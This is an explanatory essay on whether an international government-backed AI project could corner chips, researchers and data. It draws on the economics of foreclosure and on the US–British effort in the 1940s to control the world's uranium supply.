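# How an international AI project could corner the market on researchers, compute and data

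## What is an international AI project, and what does cornering an input mean?

An international AI project is an effort to develop advanced AI that several governments sponsor and oversee together. Private companies now do most of this work, and *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, describes it as confined mainly to the United States and China. Since 2023, several researchers have proposed that governments pool their money, chips and scientists in a joint project. Some want it to be the only such project in the world, or at least so far ahead that nobody else matters much. That would require control over a very large share of what AI development needs, and it is far from obvious that any group of governments could get that control.

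The definition slightly widens the one in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note for Forethought by the philosopher William MacAskill. He writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. A standards agency for AI does not count as such a project, and neither does a joint laboratory that studies only safety, according to a footnote in the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. A purely American project, the subject of Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), also falls outside the definition, however much of the market it took, because only one government would oversee it.

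No project of this kind seems to exist at the frontier, the current limit of what AI systems can do. As of December 2026, the nearest thing is the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit research laboratory with more than €1 billion for its first phase. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December. According to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the countries plan to lend it 100 million hours of chip time a year for five years, which is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running day and night. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that the largest training run possible by 2030 would use tens of millions of H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the peak capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. That is roughly a thousand times what the countries plan to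 lend.

The laboratory is not running yet either. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start, and Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that the founders still have to choose its leadership, set up its legal entities and reserve the computing time. Six months before the launch, Leicht (2026) wrote in *The Moonshot* that middle-sized powers had spent years failing to get close to the frontier, and the new laboratory has not yet changed that.

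### The proposals

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) describes the most far-reaching plan, which is also one of the oldest. A single, highly secure institution would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Signatory states would forbid everyone else to train models above a set limit, a rule known here as exclusivity. Any state could join. The paper leaves aside whether states would ever agree to the plan.

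When Belfield wrote, a frontier training run cost $10–100 million. If past trends continued, it would cost $10–100 billion within a decade, and the cluster of chips would cost around ten times as much. Few companies could pay that, so he suggests that the United States, its allies and the leading companies share the cost. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States led and its allies supported with money and parts. The partnership would begin as a pilot alongside private developers and absorb them later only if the pilot went well.

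MacAskill's plan is named after Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, and several other founders would be included because they are essential to the chip industry. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. Forethought labels the note a work in progress, and MacAskill calls it "almost certainly off-base in the specifics".

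RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found five different concepts under the label "CERN for AI", which refers to the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Chatham House, the London policy institute, discusses a version that would do safety research and would probably not control the most capable systems. The EU's InvestAI programme used the name for four computing centres, open to all companies, with about 100,000 advanced chips between them, according to The Decoder's *Europe's €200 billion AI bet signals a new era*. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) separates functions that others combine, with a Frontier AI Collaborative to spread useful systems and an AI Safety Project to study dangerous ones. Most such plans do not seek a monopoly, and neither does the partnership of middle-sized countries in Abecassis, Barry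 and colleagues (2025), *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. The exception is *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, in which Brundage wants companies and countries to merge their efforts into one civilian project that would over time become the leading developer.

| Plan | Author and date | Members | Would it be the only one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Hausenloy and colleagues, 2023 | Any state that signs | Yes, worldwide |
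| US-led allied partnership | Belfield, September 2024 | The US, allied democracies and leading companies | Not at first; it could later absorb the others |
| Intelsat for AGI | MacAskill for Forethought, January 2026, work in progress | US, UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Germany; others may buy in | Yes, at least for a time |
| CERN for AI, as leading developer | Brundage | A growing coalition of countries and companies | It would be far ahead of any others |
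| CERN for AI, as safety laboratory | Discussed by Chatham House | Not fixed | No |

Each project's purpose explains most of the last column. A project meant to advance science or European industry doesn't need to stop anyone else from developing frontier AI, but one meant to manage the dangers of advanced AI usually does. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) observes that proposals for the second kind of project generally require all frontier development to happen inside it.

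### Why anyone would want only one

Frontier developers, the organisations that train models at or near the limit of capability, are closely matched. One that stops for three months to examine a worrying model may be overtaken by one that does not. Brundage would solve this with a single project so far ahead that it could take its time, and a reckless small project could not catch up even by ignoring safety. MacAskill is thinking mainly of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up abruptly. He thinks that being able to pause during that period, even for a few months at a time, could be hugely valuable. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) starts instead from states that have agreed to limit AI development, which might relax the limits for one global project while everyone else stayed bound by them.

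Hausenloy and colleagues have a different reason. A system might become dangerous while it is still in training, so testing it afterwards comes too late. They therefore think that a lead of any length is not enough, and that others must not train such systems at all.

How much a project has to control depends on which of these arguments one accepts. Excluding rivals entirely requires control of nearly everything, or a law that works nearly everywhere, while a lead requires much less. Belfield's figures can be used to estimate roughly how long a lead would last. He thinks the largest training run could grow 10,000-fold between GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and 2030, or about 3.7-fold a year. MacAskill suggests that the project fund training runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. At that rate of growth, rivals would need about ten months to match a run three times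 the size of theirs, and about 21 months to match one ten times the size. This estimate covers only computing power, so a stolen model or a better algorithm would shorten the lead. The case for cornering chips is that taking those rivals would otherwise have bought would slow their growth and lengthen the lead.

But a lead makes anyone safer only if the project uses it to go slowly, and MacAskill accepts that his larger training runs would bring AGI sooner, in exchange for more control over when to stop and start. A monopoly would also concentrate a great deal of power, possibly more than any signatory state could match. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that many separate research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one central facility. MacAskill himself has become more hesitant. In the newsletter edition, he gives more weight to a fairly muted intelligence explosion,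 and to the chance that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI systems behave as intended.

### What it means to corner an input

An input is anything needed to develop AI. Belfield lists chips, talent, data and energy, and notes that a few large companies hold almost all of them. Technical knowledge is also an input, and Brundage would try dividing a project's algorithmic secrets among its teams so that no single leaker could take them all. The most discussed input is compute, the capacity of specialised chips to train and run AI models. The chips are physical and easy to detect, and a chip being used for one developer's training run cannot be used for another's at the same time. Data and knowledge, by contrast, can be copied without the owner losing them.

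To corner an input is to control so much of its available supply that others cannot get enough of it at a workable price. Suppose a town has 100 delivery vans and a dealer who brings in 20 new ones a year. The 100 vans are the stock, meaning what already exists, and the 20 are the flow, meaning what producers add each year. A new courier firm tries to corner vans by buying every one the dealer brings in. After a year it has 20 of the town's 120 vans, and after five years it has half of them, if none wears out. Although the firm has bought the whole flow, it has not shut out its rivals, because they still have the original 100 vans.

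It would do better in a town where the parcel trade grew very fast, because the old vans would soon be too few. Frontier AI looks more like that town. Training runs are growing almost fourfold a year, so last year's stock is soon out of date and controlling the flow of new supply matters a lot.

Whether the firm has cornered the market depends on how much its rivals need as well as on its own share. If it buys out the old owners and ends up with 85 of the 100 vans, and a rival needs ten to run a service, the remaining 15 are enough for one rival to carry on. If the firm holds 95, no rival can. In AI, the amount a rival needs is the smallest amount of compute with which somebody can still train a competitive model.

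Cornering an input is also much more expensive when its supply responds strongly to price. Elasticity of supply is the percentage by which the quantity supplied rises when the price rises by one per cent. If the firm's buying pushes the price of a van up by half and the dealer finds 40 vans a year instead of 20, supply has risen by 100 per cent on a price rise of 50 per cent, so the elasticity is 2. The firm must then buy 20 extra vans at the higher price to keep its rivals from getting them. If the dealer can find only 21 vans, the elasticity is 0.1 and the firm has to buy only one extra van.

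Cornering an input differs from monopsony, a market with one dominant buyer, though people sometimes use that word for it. A textbook monopsonist buys less than it otherwise would in order to push the price down, while a buyer attempting a corner buys more than it needs and pays a high price. A project that attempted a corner might become a monopsonist if its rivals gave up and the sellers had nobody else to sell to.

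### Use, denial and the ways to get control

A project might gather an input to use it or to keep it from others. Belfield's pilot would buy chips to train a model, and if supply were tight, his partnership would leave fewer for everyone else as a side effect. Chips bought only to keep them from others would earn nothing, so a project with that aim would look for ways to achieve it without buying. Hausenloy and colleagues would have members block exports of AI chips, their designs and the machines that make them to states outside the agreement. An excluded country is one that is outside the project and cut off from the inputs the project controls. Hausenloy and colleagues would also bar MAGIC's scientists from similar work after they leave, which would deny rivals researchers whom MAGIC no longer employs.

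Threats to withhold inputs could also help create a project. MacAskill imagines allies threatening to withhold chips or chipmaking machines from the United States, or to forbid their citizens to work on American projects, unless they are included. Belfield thinks such threats would have some force but doubts that allies who depend on American defence would carry them out.

The most obvious way to get control of an input is to buy it, which includes hiring and long-term supply contracts. This is slow because it mostly secures new supply rather than what others already hold. Belfield points out that by the time governments had agreed on a pilot, other buyers would already have ordered the current generation of chips, so the project would have to commit in advance to buying the next generation.

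A project could acquire the existing stock of chips, staff and know-how all at once by merging with the companies that hold it. There are so few of these companies that a handful of agreements might achieve what years of buying would not, but the companies have to agree. Belfield estimates that nationalising them at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, and he expects fierce legal and political opposition to taking them for less, so he prefers a partnership that lets them profit.

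Law can corner an input without the project acquiring anything. Under exclusivity, a company keeps its chips but may not use them for a large training run. Law can also give the project priority. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the US Defense Production Act might let the president direct so much compute to a government project that frontier training elsewhere became impossible in practice, though it is disputed whether this would work. A statute binds only people within its jurisdiction, and MacAskill's plan relies on trade to influence everyone else. Countries that stop training frontier models would get a share of the profits and access to the project's AI, while those that continue would lose all AI-related trade with the project's members.

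## When does buying up an input shut rivals out?

A large purchase leaves rivals with less only if producers do not replace what it takes. When a new buyer arrives, the price rises until producers supply enough extra, and other buyers give up enough, to meet the new order. How much comes from each depends on the elasticity of supply and the elasticity of the other buyers' demand, which is the percentage by which they cut their purchases when the price rises by one per cent.

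Suppose producers sell 100 units of a chip and a new buyer wants 40. The elasticity of supply is 0.2 and the elasticity of the others' demand is 0.8. Each one per cent on the price then brings 0.2 of a unit out of the producers and makes the other buyers give up 0.8, which is one unit in all. The price therefore has to rise by about 40 per cent before the newcomer has its 40 units. By then producers have added 8, and the others are buying 32 per cent less than before. As a general rule:

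percentage price rise ≈ share of output demanded ÷ (elasticity of supply + elasticity of others' demand)

If the elasticity of supply is 2 instead, each one per cent rise in price makes another 2.8 units available, so the price rises by only about 14 per cent. Most of the new buyer's chips would not otherwise have been made.

| Elasticity of supply | Elasticity of others' demand | Price rise | Extra units produced | Units the others give up |
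|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 40% | 8 | 32 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 14% | 29 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 100% | 20 | 20 |

In the last row, the price doubles, but rivals give up fewer units than in the first row because they want the chips badly enough to pay. A high price by itself shuts out only those who cannot or will not pay it. A video-games company or a university laboratory would probably cancel its order well before a frontier developer did.

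The rule is accurate for small changes and rough for large ones. If both elasticities stay constant throughout, the price in the first row rises by about 58 per cent, though the others still lose only about 30 units. The rule still gives a sense of how hard it is to corner the market. To halve what the others buy, the newcomer would have to order about 63 units in the first row. In the second row it would have to order about 175, far more than producers were making to begin with.

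Supply also responds more as time passes. A chip factory takes years to build, so at first a big order mostly raises the price, as in the recent memory-chip shortage. The high price then gives producers a reason to build. Similarly, hiring many researchers at once mostly raises wages at first, because training new ones also takes years.

### Raising rivals' costs

Economists have mostly studied this kind of buying as a tactic of private firms. In the older theory of predatory pricing, a big firm sells below cost until its rival goes bankrupt, then raises its prices again. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, pointed out that it can be better to raise the rival's costs instead. A big firm that sells below cost loses money faster than its rival, because it sells more, and may never earn it back. If it raises the rival's costs, the rival quickly cuts output, and the big firm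 can raise its own price or take the rival's customers even if the rival stays in business.

The big firm may have to pay more for the input too. The tactic is still profitable if the price it can charge for its current output rises by more than its own average cost. For example, if more expensive chips add 3 to its cost per unit but let it charge 5 more, it gains 2 on each unit. Salop and Scheffman mention an analysis of an industry-wide wage agreement that worked this way. The higher wages raised costs more for small firms, which relied on labour, than for large firms, which relied on machines.

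Krattenmaker and Salop (1986), in *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, worked out when such deals do harm. They argue that rivals don't necessarily lose whatever one buyer takes, because a buyer that signs up a supplier also stops buying from everyone else. If it takes only what it would have used anyway, supply and demand on the open market shrink together and the price need not change.

Suppose an international AI project absorbed companies that already bought 30 of the 100 chips and then ordered 40. Only ten of those would be new demand, and the price would rise by little more than 10 per cent. A merger can therefore give a project a large share of the chips without leaving outsiders much worse off, at least until the project begins to buy more than the merged companies did.

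Krattenmaker and Salop describe several ways a buyer can do more damage to its rivals. One is to control all the cheapest suppliers. A group of railways did this when it gained control of the only rail bridges across the Mississippi at St Louis, and other railways had to accept worse terms or build their own bridges or ferries.

A buyer can also take more of an input than it uses, or pay suppliers not to serve anyone else. The American aluminium company Alcoa reportedly paid power companies not to sell electricity to other aluminium makers, without taking any of that electricity itself. Krattenmaker and Salop remark that Alcoa was buying only market power. Alcoa was also accused of buying up bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium, to keep it from competitors, but the trial court did not accept that this was its intention.

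When a buyer signs exclusive deals with some suppliers, the others may charge its rivals more. If there are five equal suppliers and the buyer signs exclusive deals with three, its rivals have to buy from the other two, who may find it easy to keep prices high together. A project might raise its rivals' costs this way without meaning to, because some steps in making AI chips have only a few suppliers.

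Raising the price of an input won't shut rivals out if it is a small part of what they spend. Krattenmaker and Salop give the example of an input whose cost doubles from $1 to $2 when the other inputs cost $1,000. Computing power is one of a frontier developer's largest costs, so a sharp rise in chip prices would hurt rivals. It would also hurt the project, unless the project had fixed its own price in advance. Belfield's proposal to order the next generation of chips early could therefore give the project a price advantage as well as a secure supply.

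Outsiders often find it difficult to tell whether a buyer wants to deny rivals an input or simply needs a lot of it. *Predation by the Dominant Buyer* (Alderman and Blair, 2022) discusses a lawsuit by Ross-Simmons, an American sawmill company that closed in 2001 after years of losses. It accused its larger competitor Weyerhaeuser of deliberately overpaying for alder logs so that Ross-Simmons could not get them. The US Supreme Court set aside a verdict for Ross-Simmons in 2007. Excluded countries might well make the same accusation against a project that was only buying chips for its own training runs.

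### Paying to keep a newcomer out

A company may value an input mainly because buying it keeps it from a competitor. Gilbert and Newbery made this argument about patents in 1982, and it can be extended to chips. Suppose one company has a market to itself and earns 100. If a competitor enters, the two cut prices and earn only 40 each. One block of chips comes up for sale, and the competitor needs it to enter.

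The competitor will pay up to 40, the most it could earn. The incumbent will pay up to 60, because losing the auction would cut its earnings from 100 to 40. It therefore wins at just over 40, even if it has no use for the chips. The incumbent wins whenever two competitors would together earn less than one monopolist, here 80 against 100. In *Entry Deterrence in a Duopoly Market* (Dana and Spier, 2007), a bidder similarly pays up to its own gain from extra output plus the loss it avoids by keeping that output from a rival.

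Economists soon questioned Gilbert and Newbery's assumptions. Reinganum noted in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* that they had treated invention as certain, so that whoever spent most would get the patent. That assumption is doubtful for research but fair for chips, which a buyer can simply order. Salant (1982) objected in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* that their result holds only if patents can't be transferred afterwards. If they can, the more efficient inventor always wins the race. Chips can also be sold or rented out, so a project that wanted to deny them to others would have to turn down good offers for machines it was hardly using.

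The bigger difficulty is that there is more than one block. Suppose two are for sale and either would be enough for the competitor to enter. The incumbent would have to win both, at 40 each, spending 80 to protect 60, so it does better to let the competitor in.

Selling the blocks one after the other doesn't help the incumbent. Once only the last block is left, the incumbent is willing to pay 40 for it and ends up with 60. It expects this when the first block goes on sale. Winning the first block would leave it with 60 before paying for that block, and losing would leave it with 40, so the first block is worth only 20 to the incumbent. The competitor will pay up to 40, so it wins the first block and enters the market. With three blocks for sale, the incumbent gains nothing by winning the first, because the competitor will get the second anyway.

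Lewis's *Preemption, Divestiture, and Forward Contracting* (1983) considers a leading producer that could buy up new supplies of an essential raw material before outsiders reach them. Krishna's *Auctions with Endogenous Valuations* (1993) showed that the usual argument for why a monopoly lasts does not hold when many units of capacity arrive in sequence. Keeping a competitor out now changes the cost of keeping it out later, and this effect can be so strong that the incumbent succeeds only at the last sale. The outcome depends on when capacity arrives, how large the early blocks are compared with the later ones, how long the buying lasts relative to the life of the industry, and how much the bidders care about the future.

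AI chips look unfavourable to the incumbent on most of these counts. Producers continually bring out new chips, and the largest training runs are growing almost fourfold a year by Belfield's figures, so the early blocks are small compared with later ones. The incumbent would be better placed if a short lead were decisive. In an intelligence explosion, for example, a project might need to win only the few blocks on sale just before the explosion began.

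*Auctions with endogenous valuations* (Krishna 1999) models two equally placed bidders competing for many units in sequence. One of them ends up with every unit if final payoffs are convex, which means that each further unit adds more value than the one before. For instance, one, two, three and four units might be worth 10, 30, 60 and 100. Increasing returns to scale in production don't guarantee the same result, so it isn't enough for big training runs to be more efficient than small ones. It matters more whether being far ahead at the end is worth disproportionately more than being slightly ahead, and people who expect an intelligence explosion tend to think that it is.

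Some real-world evidence comes from a study of American drive-in cinemas between 1945 and 1957, summarised by Compass Lexecon (2026), an economics consultancy. Owners in medium-sized towns were the most likely to open early to keep competitors out. Small towns did not attract competitors, and owners in large towns could not keep them out. The comparison with AI is loose, because cinema owners were occupying a local market rather than buying up an input. But frontier AI is a very large market, which makes it more like the large towns.

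### What changes when governments are buying

A company has to stop buying when keeping a competitor out costs more than the profit it protects. Governments that think a second project would be dangerous can keep buying past that point. Suppose they value having the only project at 500, five times what the monopolist earned, and the competitor is still a company that will pay 40 a block. They can afford to win twelve blocks, for 480, while the monopolist could afford only one.

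Krattenmaker and Salop ask first whether rivals' costs rise significantly and then whether the buyer can raise its own prices as a result. A project concerned only with security can ignore the second question, because it does not need to recover what it spends from customers. Salop and Scheffman thought that a firm could raise its rivals' costs without large financial reserves because the tactic would soon pay for itself. But chips that a project buys and leaves idle would never pay for themselves, so the project would need governments willing to fund it year after year.

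If the chipmakers are in member countries, some of that money would come back, because a high price is partly a transfer from the members' taxpayers to their own companies, which the members can tax. But the country that pays most may not be the one with the chipmakers, and the members would have to agree on how to divide the cost.

The advantage over a private competitor disappears if the excluded buyer is also a government. Suppose that buyer values staying in the race at 300. Each block now costs the project 300, and with 500 at stake it can afford only one, which puts it back in the monopolist's position. *Competitive foreclosure* describes a market in which firms try to shut each other out. Both the price and the quantity they buy rise, whereas the victim of foreclosure usually faces a higher price and buys less. Two blocs that each feared being shut out would probably behave the same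 way, and chipmakers would have strong reason to expand.

Governments can sometimes avoid a bidding war by banning exports, as Hausenloy and colleagues propose. Alcoa had to pay power companies not to serve its competitors, but a state that bans chip exports doesn't have to outbid anyone. Its chipmakers do lose sales, however, and may want compensation. A ban also deals with the problem of new chips arriving each year, because it covers future output as well as current output in every country that imposes it.

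### Would such a project already be a coalition of states?

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argued that a single project might gain a lead large enough to dominate the world even in a "soft takeoff", in which AI transforms the economy gradually, much as the Industrial Revolution did but ten to a hundred times faster. In an online discussion of the argument, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that a project with more compute than all the others combined would already account for a large fraction of the world's spending, so it would be a coalition of states rather than what people usually mean by a project. Kokotajlo answered that he had meant more compute than any single rival, which is much easier to achieve.

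Christiano assumed that computers, or whatever else was about to make AI decisive, would by then take up a large part of all spending. If they do not, buying most of them would cost less. Belfield's highest estimate for the cost of a frontier cluster within a decade is about $1 trillion. If four rivals had one such cluster each, a project would need five to have more compute than all of them together. Five would cost about $5 trillion, which is less than 5 per cent of annual world output (over $100 trillion). That is probably too much for any company, but a group of rich countries could pay it over several years. They would have to do so before AI became a much larger part of the economy, because after that Christiano's point would hold.

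An international AI project is by definition a coalition of states, so the objection doesn't count against it as it does against a company. Kokotajlo notes in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) that Christiano himself accepted that a major world power might pull ahead of the others. But the objection does suggest that such a project would get most of its size from its members. A group that included the countries with most of the chips and chipmakers would start with a large share. A group without them would have to buy that share and would face the price effects described above.

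Christiano also thought that a project that kept its technology to itself would earn less than competitors who sold theirs, and would gradually fall behind in compute. Another participant suggested selling access to the AI without revealing how it worked. Kokotajlo replied that a government could tax the whole growing economy and spend the proceeds on a secretive project. That seems right as long as voters and legislators go along with it, and it gives states an advantage over companies.

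Kokotajlo later withdrew his main argument for a different reason. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second is still three seconds behind. A leading project might make only a tenth of its new discoveries itself and get the rest from published work that everyone can use. Its lead in ideas would still grow slightly, but its lead in time would shrink fast, because the others would be speeding up too.

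Something similar would happen to a lead in compute. If rivals' compute grew twice as fast as it does now, they would match a training run three times the size of theirs in about five months instead of ten. A project could prevent this by slowing its rivals' growth, or by doing so much of the world's research itself that they had little left to draw on. Kokotajlo guesses that 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a single corporation a decisive advantage. His figure refers to research progress, which a project could not secure by buying chips alone.

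## Has an international project ever cornered a scarce input?

The nearest precedent is the attempt by the United States and Britain in the 1940s to control the world's uranium and thorium. Uranium is the raw material of the atomic bomb, and thorium, a related metal, can be turned into another bomb fuel. The two governments were already working on the bomb together under the *Quebec Agreement* (Atomic Archive, 1943), which Roosevelt and Churchill had signed that August, and a joint body, the Combined Policy Committee, oversaw the work. On 13 June 1944 they added a purchasing agency, the Combined Development Trust, chaired by General Leslie Groves, who also ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme.

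Groves wanted uranium for his factories and wanted to keep it from other countries, above all the Soviet Union. In December 1945 he told the Committee that the Trust's policy was to seek exclusive control of all the world's deposits and supplies. According to the US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, the members approved this, and the American secretary of war, Robert Patterson, saw no alternative until other powers could offer adequate assurances.

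### Finding the ore and buying it

Nobody knew how much uranium the world had, because hardly anyone had needed it until then. Groves began with a secret survey, the Murray Hill Area Project. Its staff went through tens of thousands of documents, most of them in foreign languages, and compiled information on more than fifty countries, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014). Surveying and buying mineral rights were expensive. To keep Congress from finding out, the Manhattan Project moved tens of millions of dollars into Groves's personal bank account, which he used to pay for the work.

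The most important source was the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo. *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs (Spaak) to the American Ambassador* (1944), dated 26 September, sets out the terms. The mining company would deliver ore containing about 3,440,000 pounds (1,560 metric tons) of uranium oxide. The United States and Britain would also have first refusal on all Congolese uranium and thorium until ten years after the contract was complete. Belgium could keep reasonable amounts for research and ordinary industry, but it could not use the ore for energy without American and British agreement.

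In return, the buyers promised to take delivery, to help the company get what it needed to reopen the mine, and to give Belgium a fair share in any commercial use of the energy. In two later contracts, the company also insisted on protection against a fall in the value of the currency. Britain agreed to tie its payments to gold. American law forbade that, so the United States paid a 15 per cent premium instead.

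Elsewhere the Trust and its governments often controlled supplies without buying much. Brazil and the Netherlands agreed in 1945 to keep their supplies from the Soviet Union. The Indian state of Travancore had large deposits of monazite, a sand that contains thorium. Mining there had stopped and exports were under full control while Britain was still negotiating. The Trust also tried to control all of Portugal's uranium. The deposits were only big enough for extensive experiments, but Groves did not want another country to have even that much. He reported that the two governments would each also take control of the thorium stocks on their own territory.

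The partners still had to divide the ore, and they agreed to send it to the United States for weapons while the war lasted. According to US State Department records, British members of the Committee pointed out that this would leave Britain with no reserve for the future. The Committee replied that the Trust would hold any surplus and that later allocations would take all relevant factors into account. Members of an AI project would face a similar dispute if the chips they paid for were all installed in one country.

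### What the Trust controlled by the end of 1945

Groves reported the results to Patterson on 3 December 1945, in a letter published as *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves)* (1945). He called his figures rough approximations.

| What Groves measured | Trust countries | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium output of the countries then producing it | 97% | 3% |
| Large, lower-grade uranium deposits capable of early commercial development | 60% (South Africa) | 40% (Sweden) |
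| Large, low-grade uranium deposits that might be developed in ten years or more if cost did not matter | 35% (United States, India) | 65% (Soviet Union, Argentina) |
| World thorium supply | about 65% (India, Brazil) | about 35% |

People often misstate the first figure, which is the famous one. Groves was describing the output of existing producers, but the museum's account gives the figure as 97 per cent of the world's uranium ore. He had cornered almost the whole flow, but the Trust countries had only about a third of the low-grade ore that a government might eventually mine regardless of cost. Groves understood this, and wrote that there was "no possibility" of getting complete commercial and political control of the world's uranium and thorium.

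Groves still thought the Trust's position was safe. He believed only the Soviet Union and possibly Sweden might challenge it soon, and he judged Soviet ore far inferior. The Committee heard that the low-grade Soviet and Argentine deposits would need a revolution in extraction technique. Groves thought new deposits might turn up in China, Manchuria and Portuguese West Africa, but he doubted that any of these places could become a serious rival.

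He should have worried more about his assumption that 100 tons of uranium and thorium was the smallest practicable working stock for an atomic project. The main Congo contract alone was for about 1,300 tons of uranium, not counting the oxygen in the oxide. By that estimate, a rival needed less than a tenth of what the Trust was buying from one mine, so the Trust could buy most of the supply and still leave a rival enough.

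The Trust's share also depended on who governed the mines. Groves counted India among the countries that the Trust controlled because Britain ruled India, but India became independent less than two years later.

### Where the Soviet Union found its uranium

The Soviet Union was short of uranium before the Trust existed. *Physics Today* reports that when Germany invaded in June 1941, the Soviets had no significant means of extracting the ore and had not located any promising deposits. Mining in Central Asia began slowly during the war. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg 2001) describes donkeys and the occasional camel carrying ore down from the Pamir Mountains. In April 1945 the mines had 565 workers, including the builders.

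After Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the Soviet Union's first priority. The historian David Holloway says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that the government did not then know where the uranium would come from. Its first big supply came from Germany, where a Soviet team that included the physicist Yulii Khariton had found about 100 tons of uranium compounds after the German surrender. The Germans had seized some of it in Belgium, so part of it had probably come from the Congo originally.

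The Americans had tried to prevent this. They removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from an area that was due to come under Soviet occupation, and Groves had a German uranium plant bombed. But the uranium they missed was as much as Groves thought a whole project needed at minimum.

In 1946 the Soviet Union found very large uranium deposits in the Erzgebirge, the mountains between Saxony and Bohemia. Groves had not listed the area as a likely place for discoveries. The German side of the range was in the Soviet occupation zone, and the Soviet Union also made agreements to mine in Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Poland. Output grew quickly, according to Shamberg's figures.

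| Year | Uranium from Eastern Europe, tons | Uranium from Soviet Central Asia, tons |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 60 | no figure |
| 1947 | 209 | 66 |
| 1948 | 447 | 136 |
| 1949 | 979 | 200 |
| 1950 | 1,623 | 258 |

By 1949 the Soviet Union was getting nearly as much uranium in a year as the Trust's main Congo contract was to supply in total. Most of it came from abroad, through governments that could not refuse.

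Soviet uranium mining was very expensive. In 1947 the Central Asian mines processed 176,600 tons of ore to get 66 tons of uranium, or about 2,700 tons of ore per ton of metal. Holloway cites official figures for 1951 of more than 600,000 people in the Soviet atomic project, including about 200,000 mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly East Germany, and more than 100,000 prospecting and mining at home. So roughly half the workforce was finding and digging uranium, even though the project also had to build reactors, factories and closed cities. The government came close to disregarding cost completely, which Groves had said it would have to do to get Soviet ore.

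### How long the shortage delayed the Soviet bomb

Those who corner an input may not notice when they start to lose control of it. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Some American planners had expected it to take about a decade. Groves and his colleagues had little idea how much uranium Soviet mines were producing. According to Steury's *Dissecting Soviet Analysis, 1946-50*, the failure to predict the test was the most prominent specific complaint against the CIA's analysts when the agency reorganised them in 1950.

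The shortage did cause some delay, most clearly to the first experimental reactor, which needed about 45 tons of uranium that Soviet mines could not supply. Khariton later said that Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, had told him the stock from Germany saved them a year. That seems plausible, because without that stock the Soviets would have had to wait for the 60 tons that arrived from Eastern Europe during 1946 and then refine them.

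The reactor started on 25 December 1946, about sixteen months after the crash programme began. Lack of ore was only one reason it took that long. Factories also had to learn how to make very pure graphite, and they could not reliably produce uranium metal until November 1946. Once the reactor was running, the Soviet Union took 32 months to test a bomb. The Americans had taken between 31 and 32 months from their first reactor, in December 1942, to their first test, in July 1945. If uranium had still been the main obstacle after 1946, the Soviet project would probably have been slower than the American one. The comparison isn't perfect, because Soviet scientists had American secrets to help them and might have been faster still with ample uranium.

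This evidence suggests that the shortage delayed the Soviet bomb by perhaps a year, and conceivably two. The Trust caused only part of that delay. The New York Review of Books notes that even during the war, a graphite reactor would have required much more uranium than Soviet scientists could get. The main reason was that nobody had prospected for it properly. The project also had a low priority until August 1945. The Trust's own effect depends on whether Belgium, Portugal or Brazil would otherwise have sold uranium to Stalin, and they might well have refused, at least once the Cold War had begun.

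According to Holloway, governments found uranium in many kinds of rock once they had a strong reason to look for it, and the Soviet Union eventually got all it needed. Helmreich's history *Gathering rare ores* (1986) covers the Anglo-American attempt to monopolise the free world's supply from 1943 to 1954. That was about the most the Trust could hope for, because it could make agreements with friendly governments and colonies but had no way to stop mining in territory that the Red Army occupied.

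### The proposal to put every mine under one authority

A treaty might cover Soviet mines, whose output the Trust could not buy. In November 1945 the leaders of the three wartime partners proposed an international commission on atomic energy in the *Agreed Declaration between the US, UK and Canada on Atomic Energy* (1945). Meanwhile, the Trust kept buying.

The American government then had to decide what to propose to the commission, which the United Nations set up in January 1946. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, asked a board of advisers for a plan. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, chaired the board, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas. The government published their report, usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, in March 1946.

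The advisers did not think that inspectors could police national atomic industries. Much of the work of making a bomb looks the same as producing energy, so inspectors would have to judge the intentions of the people in charge. The advisers proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or control the world's uranium and thorium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. Countries could still do safer work, such as research with small quantities. Anyone else found mining uranium would be breaking the rules, whatever their purpose. The authority would therefore have had exclusive control of an input, and Hausenloy and colleagues propose similar exclusivity for large AI training runs.

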